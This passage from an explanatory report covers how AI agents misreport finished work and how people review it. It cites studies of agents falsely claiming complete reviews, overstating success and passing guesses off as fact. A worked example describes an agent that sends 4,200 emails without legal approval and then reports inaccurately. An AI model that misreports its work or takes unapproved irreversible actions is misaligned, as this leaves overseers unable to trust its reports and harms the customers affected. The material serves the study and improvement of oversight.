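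*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents disclose unfinished work. The researchers gave 12 recent models five review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each job fitted into every model's context window, so the agents could have read them all. The researchers also planted defects in the files. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

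Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention any unopened files.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
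| It left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to find. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the work was thorough, but its reader knows that somebody still has to check the other files, while a reader given a false claim of completeness has no reason to check them.

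These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Some newer models do better on other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. Digital Applied (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic test in which models summarised a programming session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. But in the study by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. One possible reason for the difference is that a failed test produces an error message and an unopened file doesn't.

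Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but readers should probably spend their time checking claims of success.

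### Reports that follow the plan

Suppose the agent's plan for the renewal job is to check the list against billing, write the email and send it. The billing query fails, so the agent skips the check. It then reports, "I checked the list, wrote the email and sent it." The report sounds right to the manager because it matches the plan the manager approved.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern in 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a trace and a report. They reduced each of the three to a sequence of action types, such as read, write and run. They then calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, and how much in the trace.

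Reports generally resembled the plan no more than the trace, with a median difference of zero. When the agent followed its plan exactly, the report tended to be closer to the trace. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan (correlation 0.55).

Part of this correlation may come from the method. If a trace contains few types of action, it will match both the plan and the report poorly, so the agent will seem to have departed from its plan and the report will seem to follow the plan. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't fully rule out the problem. The measure also can't show whether a particular report was false, or why the agent wrote it that way.

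Still, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, so departures from the plan are common enough to check for. A reader who knows that a job ran into trouble can look for each planned step in the trace.

### False and unsupported claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, one per session, and compared the claims in each with the conversation and tool calls that came before it. It classed a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

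Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The true share may be higher, because the surviving records were not enough to check some claims. Unlike the episodes Tang and colleagues collected, this sample doesn't depend on programmers' complaints. But it comes from developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ in a company or in office work.

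Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 claims from other sessions to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. Each time, a developer had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit several categories.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent the code to the wrong repository |
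| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, although the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of missing sound, presented as the actual cause |
| Evidence that belongs to something else | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

Agents that overstate their results have often done real work. In the "Done" case, the agent combined the changes correctly and the code passed 225 tests, but the agent then sent it to the wrong place. If the developer had asked whether the tests had passed, the truthful answer would have been yes. The developer found the error only because the original request to merge the code still showed conflicts.

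Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns, with a median of three. The recorded time for the agent's responses and tool calls averaged 12.7 minutes. These figures include repairs to the work as well as corrections to the report. They cover only errors that a developer noticed, so they don't include the harm from decisions people based on a false report.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees only a convincing summary can't tell whether the work was done. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation for false claims by its older model o3, which is that graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by adding impossible tasks to its training and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still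 misleading in 93.6% of the incomplete reviews.

### How an assumption becomes a statement of fact

An agent can report a guess as fact. In the missing-sound case, an app played no audio, and an assessment that the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving any. In its final report, the agent stated that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although it had observed nothing in between that singled out this component as the cause.

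In the renewal job, the agent can turn an assumption into a fact without dropping a single hedge.

| Stage | What the agent writes | What "lapsed" means |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | "The customer database has a column called 'lapsed'. I'll use that." | Marked as lapsed in one table |
| Running the query | "Found 4,200 lapsed subscribers." | The reader can no longer tell |
| Reporting | "Sent the offer to all 4,200 lapsed subscribers." | Apparently, people who have lapsed |

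The phrase "4,200 lapsed subscribers" depends on the agent's choice to use the customer database, but the agent never states that this is the right source, so the manager finds no claim to disagree with.

The agent can avoid this by naming the source wherever it gives the number, as in "4,200 people marked as lapsed in the customer database". This is six words longer than "4,200 lapsed subscribers", but a manager who knows about the billing table will notice the problem at once.

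### Checking a report against the trace

Software can do part of the comparison between report and trace. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra. The tool finds the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions cover the kinds of error in the researchers' classification. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

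| Check | Unfaithful claims it caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| The same model with a one-sentence request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector therefore misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of its alarms is false. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of its errors, in which case the detector is less accurate than it looks. The one-sentence request is much weaker, but anyone who can give a second agent the trace can use it today.

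A weaker model used as a judge may accept far too many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then coded 99 of them by hand. The human coder found 63 of the 99 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Even a perfect check of this kind can only show that the report agrees with the trace. The check can flag "all 4,200 lapsed subscribers" as too strong if the agent compared the two tables and found 600 disputed subscribers. But if the agent never opened the billing table, nothing in the trace contradicts the claim.

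A check for false claims will also miss some of what the agent leaves out. Yang, He and colleagues warn developers that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places, but in one of them it had done only the preparation. A good correction keeps the six completed labels in the report and flags the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work that the agent had completed.

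### How readers judge confidence

Readers who don't open the trace have to judge a report largely by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this with short answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

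The paper defines the calibration gap as the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's. In one of its illustrations, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, while the reader, who sees only a fluent explanation, puts it at 95%. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

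Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. A long work report may therefore seem more trustworthy than a short one, even if the extra sentences contain no evidence.

People did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by selecting only the responses to explanations where the two matched. In those responses, the calibration gap was narrower and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to correct the model. The manager in the renewal job knows which table is right, so a report that expressed doubt in the right place would be more useful there.

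The models in that study were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now very old. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied whether people can learn to correct for an overconfident AI. They showed 200 people a simulated AI's answers with confidence scores and asked whether each answer was right. With an overconfident AI, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten of 50. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to adapt.

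This is encouraging, but the participants found out after every round whether they had been right. A manager may find out weeks later that a recipient list was wrong, or may never find out. The experiment also used scores that separated right answers from wrong ones very well, which real models' scores often don't. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of whether models could identify an author's age, stated confidence wasn't a useful guide to correctness for five of six frontier models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models without extended reasoning and found that their stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

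*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach substantially different probabilities to the same expression, such as "likely". An agent's report is more useful when it gives the reason for the agent's doubt. A manager who reads "billing has 600 fewer people" knows where to look, whereas "I am 85% confident in the recipient list" gives the manager nothing to check.

A manager who still wants a confidence score should probably not ask the agent that wrote the report. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models judged answers more accurately when the answers appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own. The manager can paste the report into a new session and ask for the score there.

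### A format for the work report

Yang, He and colleagues recommend that a claim of success specify the version it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether this improves readers' decisions. The five parts below apply the same idea to work of any kind.

| Part | What the agent should write | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
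| Result | What it did, with sources for the numbers | "Done" |
| Assumptions | What it treated as settled without being told or checking | "I made some reasonable assumptions" |
| Not checked | Parts of the job it skipped, and checks it did not make | Silence, which readers may take for completeness |
| Evidence | For each important claim, a record that the reader can open | A link that supports only part of the claim |
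| What would change the answer | The fact most likely to overturn the result, and its effect | "Results may vary" |

The evidence in an agent's report has to support the exact claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the support was weak. In one of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent reported "All clean" after a code check. The line it had kept from the check's output showed only that the tool had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. If the agent had put that line next to the claim, a developer could have seen that the line didn't rule out errors.

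Suppose the manager sent the original seven-word request and the company had no technical limits. The agent noticed that the two tables disagreed, chose the customer database and sent 4,200 emails. A misleading report could read: "Done! I sent the renewal offer to all 4,200 lapsed subscribers. I verified the recipient list, and every email was delivered successfully."

| Claim | What the trace contains |
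|---|---|
| "Done" | No search for an approval of the text or a do-not-contact list |
| "All 4,200 lapsed subscribers" | A query that returned 4,200 people from the customer database, and another that returned 3,600 from billing |
| "I verified the recipient list" | A check that every row had an email address |
| "Every email was delivered" | A message that the mailing tool had accepted 4,200 emails for sending |

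Each claim except "Done" starts from something that the agent really did, then goes further. A sound report on exactly the same work would look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | "I sent the renewal offer to 4,200 people marked as lapsed in the customer database. The mailing tool accepted all the emails. I don't know how many arrived." |
| Assumptions | "I assumed that the customer database was the right source. Billing lists only 3,600 of these people as lapsed." |
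| Not checked | "Approvals: I did not check whether anyone had to approve the text. Exclusions: I did not look for a do-not-contact list." |
| Evidence | "The recipients are in recipients.csv, and the mailing tool's log is in send_log.csv." |
| What would change the answer | "If billing is right, 600 people received the offer by mistake. They are in only_in_database.csv." |

The emails can't be recalled, but a manager who reads the sound report knows to keep 4,200 out of any forecast, tell the legal team, and compare the recipients with the do-not-contact list. That comparison will identify the other 150 people who should not have received the offer.

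An agent that never thought of a do-not-contact list would not mention one unprompted, so its report should also go through the standing list of topics to ask about. The agent then has to write "not checked" next to any topic it did not look into. As with handoff notes, the harness, not the agent, should fill in the number of emails and the sending log.

You can test an agent's reports by asking it to review 30 documents, one of which can't be opened, and seeing whether the report mentions the problem. You can then check the trace to see how many of the other 29 it opened.

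## Checking finished work and finding hidden assumptions

To decide whether to accept finished work, a reviewer needs to work out what the job required and what the agent assumed, then find where the two differ. For example, an agent given the original seven-word renewal request might assume the customer database is correct and send 4,200 emails.

| What the job required | What the agent assumed | Where they differ |
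|---|---|---|
| Email people who have lapsed in billing | "Lapsed" means marked as lapsed in the customer database | 600 people who have not lapsed |
| Leave out people on the do-not-contact list | Every lapsed subscriber may get the offer | 150 people |
| Wait for legal approval | The request was permission to send | All 4,200 emails |

The manager won't find this table anywhere and has to reconstruct it. The database query in the trace reveals the first assumption, but no step points to the second.

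### What people miss in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system with editable plans and approval prompts. Its ordinary trace lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

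In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once, as a busy user might. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Job | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The participant had added side dishes, and the log listed three items when the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
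| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer. Washington State residents pay different prices, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. One found out because the agent asked about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

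The agent made inconsistent assumptions about where the family lived. It assumed they were local for a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, but assumed they weren't for the aquarium, whose website requires residents to tick a box. It seems to have taken whichever option needed less effort, so a setting that the agent left unchanged is a good place to look for a hidden assumption.

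Some participants had doubts but didn't act on them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the agent anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements as a checklist, along with the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct, and they could also open the full trace.

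| Design | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The participants' comments are a better reason to prefer the specification. Several praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". But some found the checklist hard to connect with what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs.

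### Faster and more confident, but barely more accurate

The final interface therefore put the specification next to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had left the requirement unknown, and a red cross meant it had found contradicting information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

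| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer, overall | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

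The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. Individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds, so the difference is roughly two thirds of the spread. The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

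Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The detailed results imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so listing the assumptions did not help this group catch more errors in total. The two extra correct judgements came from fewer people rejecting right answers.

With only 12 people, the study can't rule out that such lists help. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, and the interval for time includes zero. Studies this small are more useful for identifying the mistakes people make than for estimating how often they make them. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and its interval almost reaches zero. It is a reason for caution when designing a review screen, but not a reliable estimate of how much confidence would rise elsewhere.

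The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A checklist that the agent filled in itself would have the same weakness.

### Why a sensible process misleads

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Checking the process did help several people catch errors, because they noticed a step that made no sense or was missing. But a sensible process can still contain a wrong fact, just as a sensible plan for the renewal mailing can hide the choice of table.

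People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The manager would do the same by confirming that the list had 4,200 names and that 4,200 emails went out.

To find a wrong fact, the reviewer has to compare the step with something outside it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, recorded how 20 regular users of agents did this in 46 sessions reviewing finished jobs. In half the sessions, participants had a chat window with the prompt, the agent's progress and the results. In the other half, they also had a graph of the agent's steps and could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. They judged the job correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

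The graph was most useful when an error changed its shape. In one job, the prompt left out the requirement to save non-fiction books on a third sheet. All five people with the graph realised that the job was incomplete, compared with four of six without it, and one pointed to the missing third branch. In another job, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. The graph contained little evidence of that mistake, and three of six people with the graph caught it, compared with two of six without. An overview of the main actions can hide an error within one of them, which may also be why the flowchart did so poorly in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

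What the participants compared seems to have mattered more than how much they looked at.

| What the participant examined | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the researchers could observe | 0 of 3 |
| Only the result | 1 of 10 |
| Only the graph | 0 of 2 |
| The result and the graph, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Two or more sources compared with each other, such as the prompt and the result | 17 of 23 |

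The participants chose how to review, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. Every job also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show how often a suspicious reviewer would reject good work.

### Checks that could not have failed

A reviewer can put effort into checking work and still not learn whether it is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose programs sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

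In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. The participant's own check produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant misread it.

One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A reviewer who tests it only on ordinary charges will get the right total and miss the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes it, because the balance should be zero but the program shows the full charge.

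A check is useful only if it would turn out differently when the work is wrong. If the manager looks up the 4,200 recipients in the customer database, all of them will be marked as lapsed, because that is where the agent got the names. Looking them up in billing instead would reveal the 600 errors.

The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed one defect in 8% of cases and another in 75%.

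### Serious failures that people expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures in their Reddit collection into 23 kinds, a classification they call MANDATE. The 73 users in their survey read examples and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each person rated five kinds of failure, so each kind received 14 to 17 ratings.

People tended to rate the kinds they considered more serious as harder to notice (correlation −0.61). The kinds rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting an action the agent never took.

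These are opinions about written examples, not measurements of what people catch. Participants may also have judged a failure more serious because it sounded hidden. Their answers about past experience leave out any failures they never noticed. The Reddit posts came largely from programming communities, and the model that searched them found only about two thirds of the failures that human readers identified in a sample.

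The study also gives reviewers a reason to use a written list. When the researchers asked participants to recall a failure, the group came up with only 14 of the 23 kinds. When participants were shown examples, each kind turned out to have happened to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 had encountered an agent that flattered or apologised too much, but none mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks only "Did anything go wrong?" will probably miss things that a list of approvals, exclusions and sources would bring to mind.

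### Automation complacency

People check less when a system usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes this automation complacency as monitoring a system too rarely and therefore missing failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, demonstrated it with 40 people in a flight simulation. After about 20 minutes, participants detected far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well in both cases. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and people usually delegate work so that they can do other tasks. Something similar may be happening with agents. Yu, Jia and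 colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. They approved 30.1% of the code in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, because the agents' code may have improved.

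A visible failure can make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between them. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A team could still use this effect by occasionally planting a known fault in finished work, as it might when testing its approval prompts, and removing it after the review.

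### A review procedure

The four steps below follow from these findings, but nobody has tested them together.

A reviewer should first write the acceptance criteria, before reading the agent's report, because seeing an answer can influence how people judge it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's top answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Seeing a result can also change what people are willing to accept. One participant in the aquarium study received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". That may well have been a sensible decision, but having the original requirement written down makes it easier to decide deliberately. For each criterion, the reviewer should also name a record that could prove the work wrong. They can add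 criteria after reading the report, but should give a reason for dropping one.

The next things to check are actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages. The records of the system that carried them out are more reliable than the agent's account, since agents often overstate their success. It helps to check these actions before the remaining work because you may still be able to stop the rest of a batch, and the people affected may need to know quickly. An approval prompt before the action is better still, but people miss problems there too.

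The next step is to take the assumption that would change the result most if it were wrong and test it against a source the agent didn't rely on. You can often find this assumption by asking "according to what?" about each important word in the report's main claim. If an agent does the comparison, it needs a specific question, such as "Which of these recipients have not lapsed according to billing?" If it is only asked to "check the list", it may repeat the check it has already made.

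The last step is to check a random sample of whatever remains. The first few rows of a file are a poor sample because they may all come from the same place or date. Even if one item in seven is wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about 5% of the time.

A proper review takes time. Participants in the coding study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference was presumably time spent on repairs. A draft that the manager will rewrite anyway doesn't need all four steps, but a mailing to thousands of customers does.

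### Reviewing the renewal mailing

The manager sees that the agent has finished but does not open its report yet. The manager uses the standing list of approvals, exclusions and sources as a reminder of what to write down.

| Step | What the manager does | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | Writes "Legal approved this text before we sent it. Nobody on the do-not-contact list received it. Every recipient has lapsed in billing. I expect about 3,450 people." | Nothing yet |
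| Check what nobody can undo | Opens the mailing tool's log, asks the legal team for its written approval, and compares all the recipients with the do-not-contact list | The agent sent 4,200 emails without approval, 150 of them to people the company must not contact |
| Test one assumption | Asks "lapsed according to what?", finds the customer database in the trace, and compares all the recipients with billing | 600 recipients have not lapsed |
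| Sample the rest | Opens 20 of the sent emails at random and reads them | Any wrong names, broken links or formatting faults |

The manager needs both comparisons. The 150 people on the do-not-contact list have lapsed, so checking them against billing wouldn't reveal a problem. The other 600 aren't on that list, so the first comparison doesn't find them.

Sampling would have been a poor substitute. If the manager had looked up 20 random recipients in both places, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 600, but only about a 52% chance of finding at least one of the 150. Raising the second figure to 95% would take a sample of about 82 people. A spreadsheet can compare the complete lists in seconds and identify everyone affected.

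The manager can also use the expected number to check whether the search is complete. Subtracting the 600 and the 150 leaves 3,450, so the two errors account for the whole difference. If they didn't, the manager would have to look for another assumption.

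## How errors and lost doubts spread through later steps

A number can stay in use long after the job that produced it ends. Suppose nobody reviews the renewal mailing, and a week later a colleague copies 4,200 from the agent's report into a report on churn, the number of subscribers the company loses. The colleague sees the number but not the agent's doubt about which of the two tables to use.

### How a close call comes to look certain

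A tool call, a table cell or a one-line answer records an agent's choice but not how close the choice was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent might strongly favour one, at 95% against 3% and 2%, or be almost undecided, at 36%, 34% and 30%. Either way it sends the top query, and the search tool receives the same text. A later step that sees only the query can't tell the two cases apart.

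Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when an uncertain choice is passed on in a finished, valid form and later steps rely on it more than they should. In one of their illustrations, somebody asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but one agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Nothing in this note is plainly wrong, so the next agent has no reason to suspect that the question was ambiguous.

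The June 2026 position paper supports its argument with small validation tests. In the main test, a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions by searching the web. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They counted the model as uncertain if the answers fell into many groups. They then tested how well a later component could recognise the uncertain cases from what it received.

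The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that the component ranks a random uncertain case as more doubtful than a random certain one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the next step received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 |
| The answer and a signal from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

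A question's apparent difficulty could not replace an uncertainty signal, because the model was highly uncertain about nearly the same share of questions labelled easy (78%) and hard (77%). In another comparison, later agents were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, whichever model they ran on.

These tests cover one narrow kind of work, and the table shows whether doubt survived the handoff, not whether it led to better decisions. The method also defines doubt as variation between answers, so it would class an agent that chose the customer database in all 20 runs as certain. Passing doubt along therefore helps only when the agent is unsure.

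### How errors add up

If a job has five steps, each 95% reliable, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.95⁵, or 77%, assuming the errors are independent. A check that catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step would cut each step's error rate from 5% to 1% and raise the job's chance of success to 95%.

| Number of steps | No checks | A check at every step |
|---|---|---|
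| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

An 80% catch rate is optimistic for a person reviewing an agent's work. In the interface study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, checking all five steps would raise reliability to 89%. The calculation also assumes that a check never introduces an error into correct work.

A single check at the end that catches and corrects 80% of wrong results also raises the five-step job's success rate from 77% to 95%, with one check instead of five. This works for a draft, which the agent can redo, but not for a mailing, because the emails have already gone out by then. A wrong total at the end also doesn't show which step caused the error.

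Multiplying reliabilities gives the right answer only if errors at different steps are unrelated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, demonstrate this with a coin. If two steps both succeed whenever the coin lands heads, each is 50% reliable and multiplication gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the true chance is zero. For two steps with reliabilities p₁ and p₂, whose successes have a correlation of ρ, the exact formula is:

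chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 95% steps, this gives 90% when ρ is 0 and 95% when ρ is 1. Errors that tend to occur together make a fully correct job more likely than multiplication suggests. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text. For both models they tested there, multiplication underestimated how often runs of more than a few steps were error-free.

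### When every step inherits the same mistake

When several steps rely on the same wrong source, checking their results against that source won't reveal the error. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the customer database is the wrong source, and an agent uses it in five steps, carrying out each perfectly. There is then a 70% chance that all five results are right and a 30% chance that all five are wrong. Checking the results against the database would catch none of these errors, so the chance that the job is right would stay at 70% however many such checks the company added. One comparison with billing that caught and corrected the error 80% of the time would raise that chance to 94%.

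The same problem affects the popular remedy of giving several agents the same task and taking the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) builds a reliability scheme on this idea. It assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors, and that agents that err do not systematically give the same wrong answer.

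Rerunning an agent with a new random seed may prevent a slip in a calculation, but the agent still works from the same brief and the same table. Three agents that count the rows in the customer database will all report 4,200. Their agreement is good evidence that the count is accurate, but it doesn't show that these were the right people to count.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually about 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

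Better models may still make the same errors as one another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different providers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the four models tested were all wrong on six of 46 hard science questions. When models from two providers were both wrong, both tended to be confident, but there were too few such cases to show that they chose the same wrong option more often than chance.

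A second agent is more useful if it starts from different data. The manager could ask it to count lapsed subscribers from payment records without showing it the first agent's list. If the two counts match, that is stronger evidence that they're right, because the same wrong table can't have produced both.

### Estimating inherited risk

An agent may be confident in its own step and still be wrong because it relied on a bad input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, propose a way to estimate this risk while a group of agents is working. A step is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and adopts none from its inputs. The rule is:

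risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − acceptance × input risk)

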